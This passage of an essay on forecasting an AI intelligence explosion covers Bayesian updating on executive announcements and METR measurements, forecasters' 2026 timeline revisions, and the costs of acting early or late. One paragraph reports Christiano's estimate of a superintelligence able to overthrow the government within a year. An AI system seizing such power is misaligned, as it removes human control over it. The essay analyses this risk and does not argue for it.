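These measures compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. Higher chip prices would raise compute's share of spending, but they would not lead a company to give its own agents a larger share of its chips or to employ fewer researchers. A simultaneous change in all three would be hard to explain without automation.

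Even then, the figures might come too late. Chan and colleagues warn that most such measures record automation that has already happened, and that they might barely change at the most important step. If AI does 95% of the research but has to wait for people to do the rest, automating the last 5% could speed up progress enormously while hardly changing the measured amount of automation.

### How far should an announcement move anyone?

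The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The table applies this to a listener who starts at 10%. All its numbers are illustrative.

| What the listener hears | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| An executive announces that an explosion has begun | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| After that, a second executive repeats it | 1.2 | 1 to 2.5 | 29% |
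| Instead of the second executive, an independent team measures a speed-up | 5 | 5 to 3 | 63% |

The second executive's announcement adds little evidence because it is not independent of the first. Both executives see the same benchmark results, talk to the same investors and read the same news, and the second has also heard the first. Suppose that, after the first announcement, the second executive makes the same claim 60% of the time if it is true and 50% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2.

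Treating repeated announcements as independent evidence gives absurd results. If five executives each make an announcement with a likelihood ratio of 3, a listener who started at 10% would end up at 96%. If the first announcement has a ratio of 3 and the other four have a ratio of 1.2 each, the listener would end up at 41%.

An independent measurement deserves more weight, but how much depends on the claim. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence that AI is speeding up AI progress than that the speed-up sustains itself. If METR would find a doubling 90% of the time when the speed-up sustains itself and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 2.25, and someone who gave a self-sustaining speed-up a 25% chance should raise that to 43%. METR also relied on scores that Anthropic had measured, so its finding was not fully independent.

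A single benchmark reading should usually move the listener much less. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of four hours and 49 minutes on its original tasks, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Suppose the listener would expect exactly this reading in an explosion and half of it under steady progress. Because the interval is so wide, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.9, which would raise the listener's probability of an explosion from 10% to 17%.

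Forecasters can decide on these ratios before the evidence arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomized trial that tested whether language models help novices with molecular biology lab work. The institute asked forecasters to predict the result and to record in advance how it would change their estimates of biological risk. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw results from the trial and one another's forecasts.

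Writing down the possible updates can also show that one is overdue. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a coming report will find a large speed-up, which would raise her estimate to 40%, and a 20% chance that it will find none, which would lower it to 10%. Her estimate should already be 34%, the weighted average. If it is 15%, she should raise it before the report appears.

### How forecasters moved in 2026

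Expert opinion changed direction so fast that commentary was out of date by the time it was published. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the host recalls recording a video on why many experts had started to expect general AI later than before, and says opinion was already swinging back when he published it. Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

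The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has published the clearest record of how its forecasts have changed. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. That part of the update comes from a change in his judgement about what an automated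 coder needs, not from a faster trend.

The group's forecast dates barely changed in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added coding uplift and revenue to their evidence, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs.

METR's November assessment surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, while METR's range was 1.3x to 3x. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers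 without AI.

When a result had less than a 4% chance, the forecaster has to ask whether the forecast or the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up of this size 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who believed the 4% should then move only to 20%, and reaching 80% would take a likelihood ratio of 96. The group instead looked for faults in its model, which is reasonable because a model's output doesn't account for the chance that the model itself is wrong. The 4% was therefore probably too low to begin with.

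When the group conditioned its model on the 1.7x figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. A simple extrapolation of staff-reported uplift gave mid-2028. Because the group's methods gave different dates, accepting METR's figure does not settle what happens next.

Other writers changed their minds too. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

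These changes of mind are not independent evidence either. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their forecasts in response to the same METR report. They also consulted one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with her post, and Patel worked on parts of his essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Someone who has already updated on METR's report should therefore update only a little more on learning that these people did too, unless they offer new evidence or arguments. Patel did, because he also relied on AI's progress in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answers.

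Mowshowitz thinks many of the updates were overdue and that METR's result should not have been such a shock, since Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x in September. He also worries that some people have overreacted and now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

The most recent forecasts still differ by decades, partly because they are about different events.

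| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, April and May | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Superforecaster panel, April and May | The same | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Mowshowitz, November | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
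| Kokotajlo, November | An explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Ege Erdil, November | The same | About 20% |
| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) and are conditional on the milestone arriving this century. The panels answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment, so their forecasts don't reflect either. The milestone is also so broad that AI could transform its own field without reaching it, if good professionals still outperformed AI in one occupation.

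Erdil's two forecasts in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) are consistent, since a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 leaves room for a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also made predictions that anyone can check within about a year. He expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

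Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports a more alarming forecast. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

### Is *AI 2027* ahead of events or behind them?

By METR's figures, AI's speedup of research is about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. But progress on the scenario's numerical predictions has been slower than forecast. The AI Futures Project estimated in February that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that to about 75% in July after a preliminary analysis.

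The February figure also depended on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A critic or an admirer could therefore have cited an accurate figure that suited their view. The group preferred the lower figures.

Both verdicts can be right if AI became useful to researchers at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives some support for this. Its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but now expects it to be a decent amount faster, partly because AI has turned out to be more useful at a given level of capability, which speeds up AI research. Or METR may have overestimated AI's share of the speed-up, in which case *AI 2027* may not be behind events.

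### If no sign will convince everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect a moment when everyone agrees that powerful AI is close. He began with a psychology experiment from the 1960s, in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it.

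Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful more because it makes leaving socially acceptable than because it tells people there is a fire, since everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He saw no equivalent for AI. After each new result, respected people could still say that artificial general intelligence was decades away, and anyone who reacted would risk looking foolish. Even inventors may not know how close they are. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away.

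The reaction to METR's assessment only partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. A measurement from inside one company changed many prominent forecasts within two weeks, which is more than he might have expected. Many sceptics remain, and some of them may be right. Everyone in the experiment could see real smoke, whereas people disagree about whether AI is showing any comparable warning sign. Yudkowsky's argument explains why experts' calm is weak evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to think that danger is near.

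Waiting for proof could still mean acting too late. On an index like the ECI, a twelvefold speed-up would be unmistakable after about four months, but by then AI would have made what used to be four years of progress. Fisher, in *Why AI is accelerating, and why we have little time left*, writes that anyone who waits for "a clearer signal" will have missed the chance to make a difference. But this argument doesn't distinguish a good signal from a bad one. Someone could have used it in 1970, when *Life* magazine promised a machine of average human intelligence within eight years.

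False alarms also do harm. They can lead to unnecessary restrictions that delay useful technology, and each one makes people less likely to respond to the next alarm. When METR published its time-horizon estimate for Mythos, the critic Gary Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that social media had filled with alarm over a graph people were misreading.

One can compare these costs with a simple rule. Let *C* be the cost of acting when there is no explosion, and *L* the loss that acting would prevent if there is one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of an explosion exceeds

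*C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose *L* is 50 units. Making companies report how they divide their compute might do 1 unit of harm, and would be worthwhile above a probability of about 2%. A long pause in development might do 30 units of harm, and would be worthwhile only above 37.5%. The listener at 25% should therefore support the reporting rule but not the pause, while the one who reached 63% should support both. Waiting until one is 90% sure makes sense only if a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a missed explosion.

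People who agree on the probability can still disagree about *L*. The experts in the pilot study thought catastrophe far more likely than the superforecasters did, so they should be willing to act on much weaker evidence. Conversely, Kokotajlo and Erdil put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at over 50% and about 20% respectively, but agreed that either figure is high enough for the world to need a plan.
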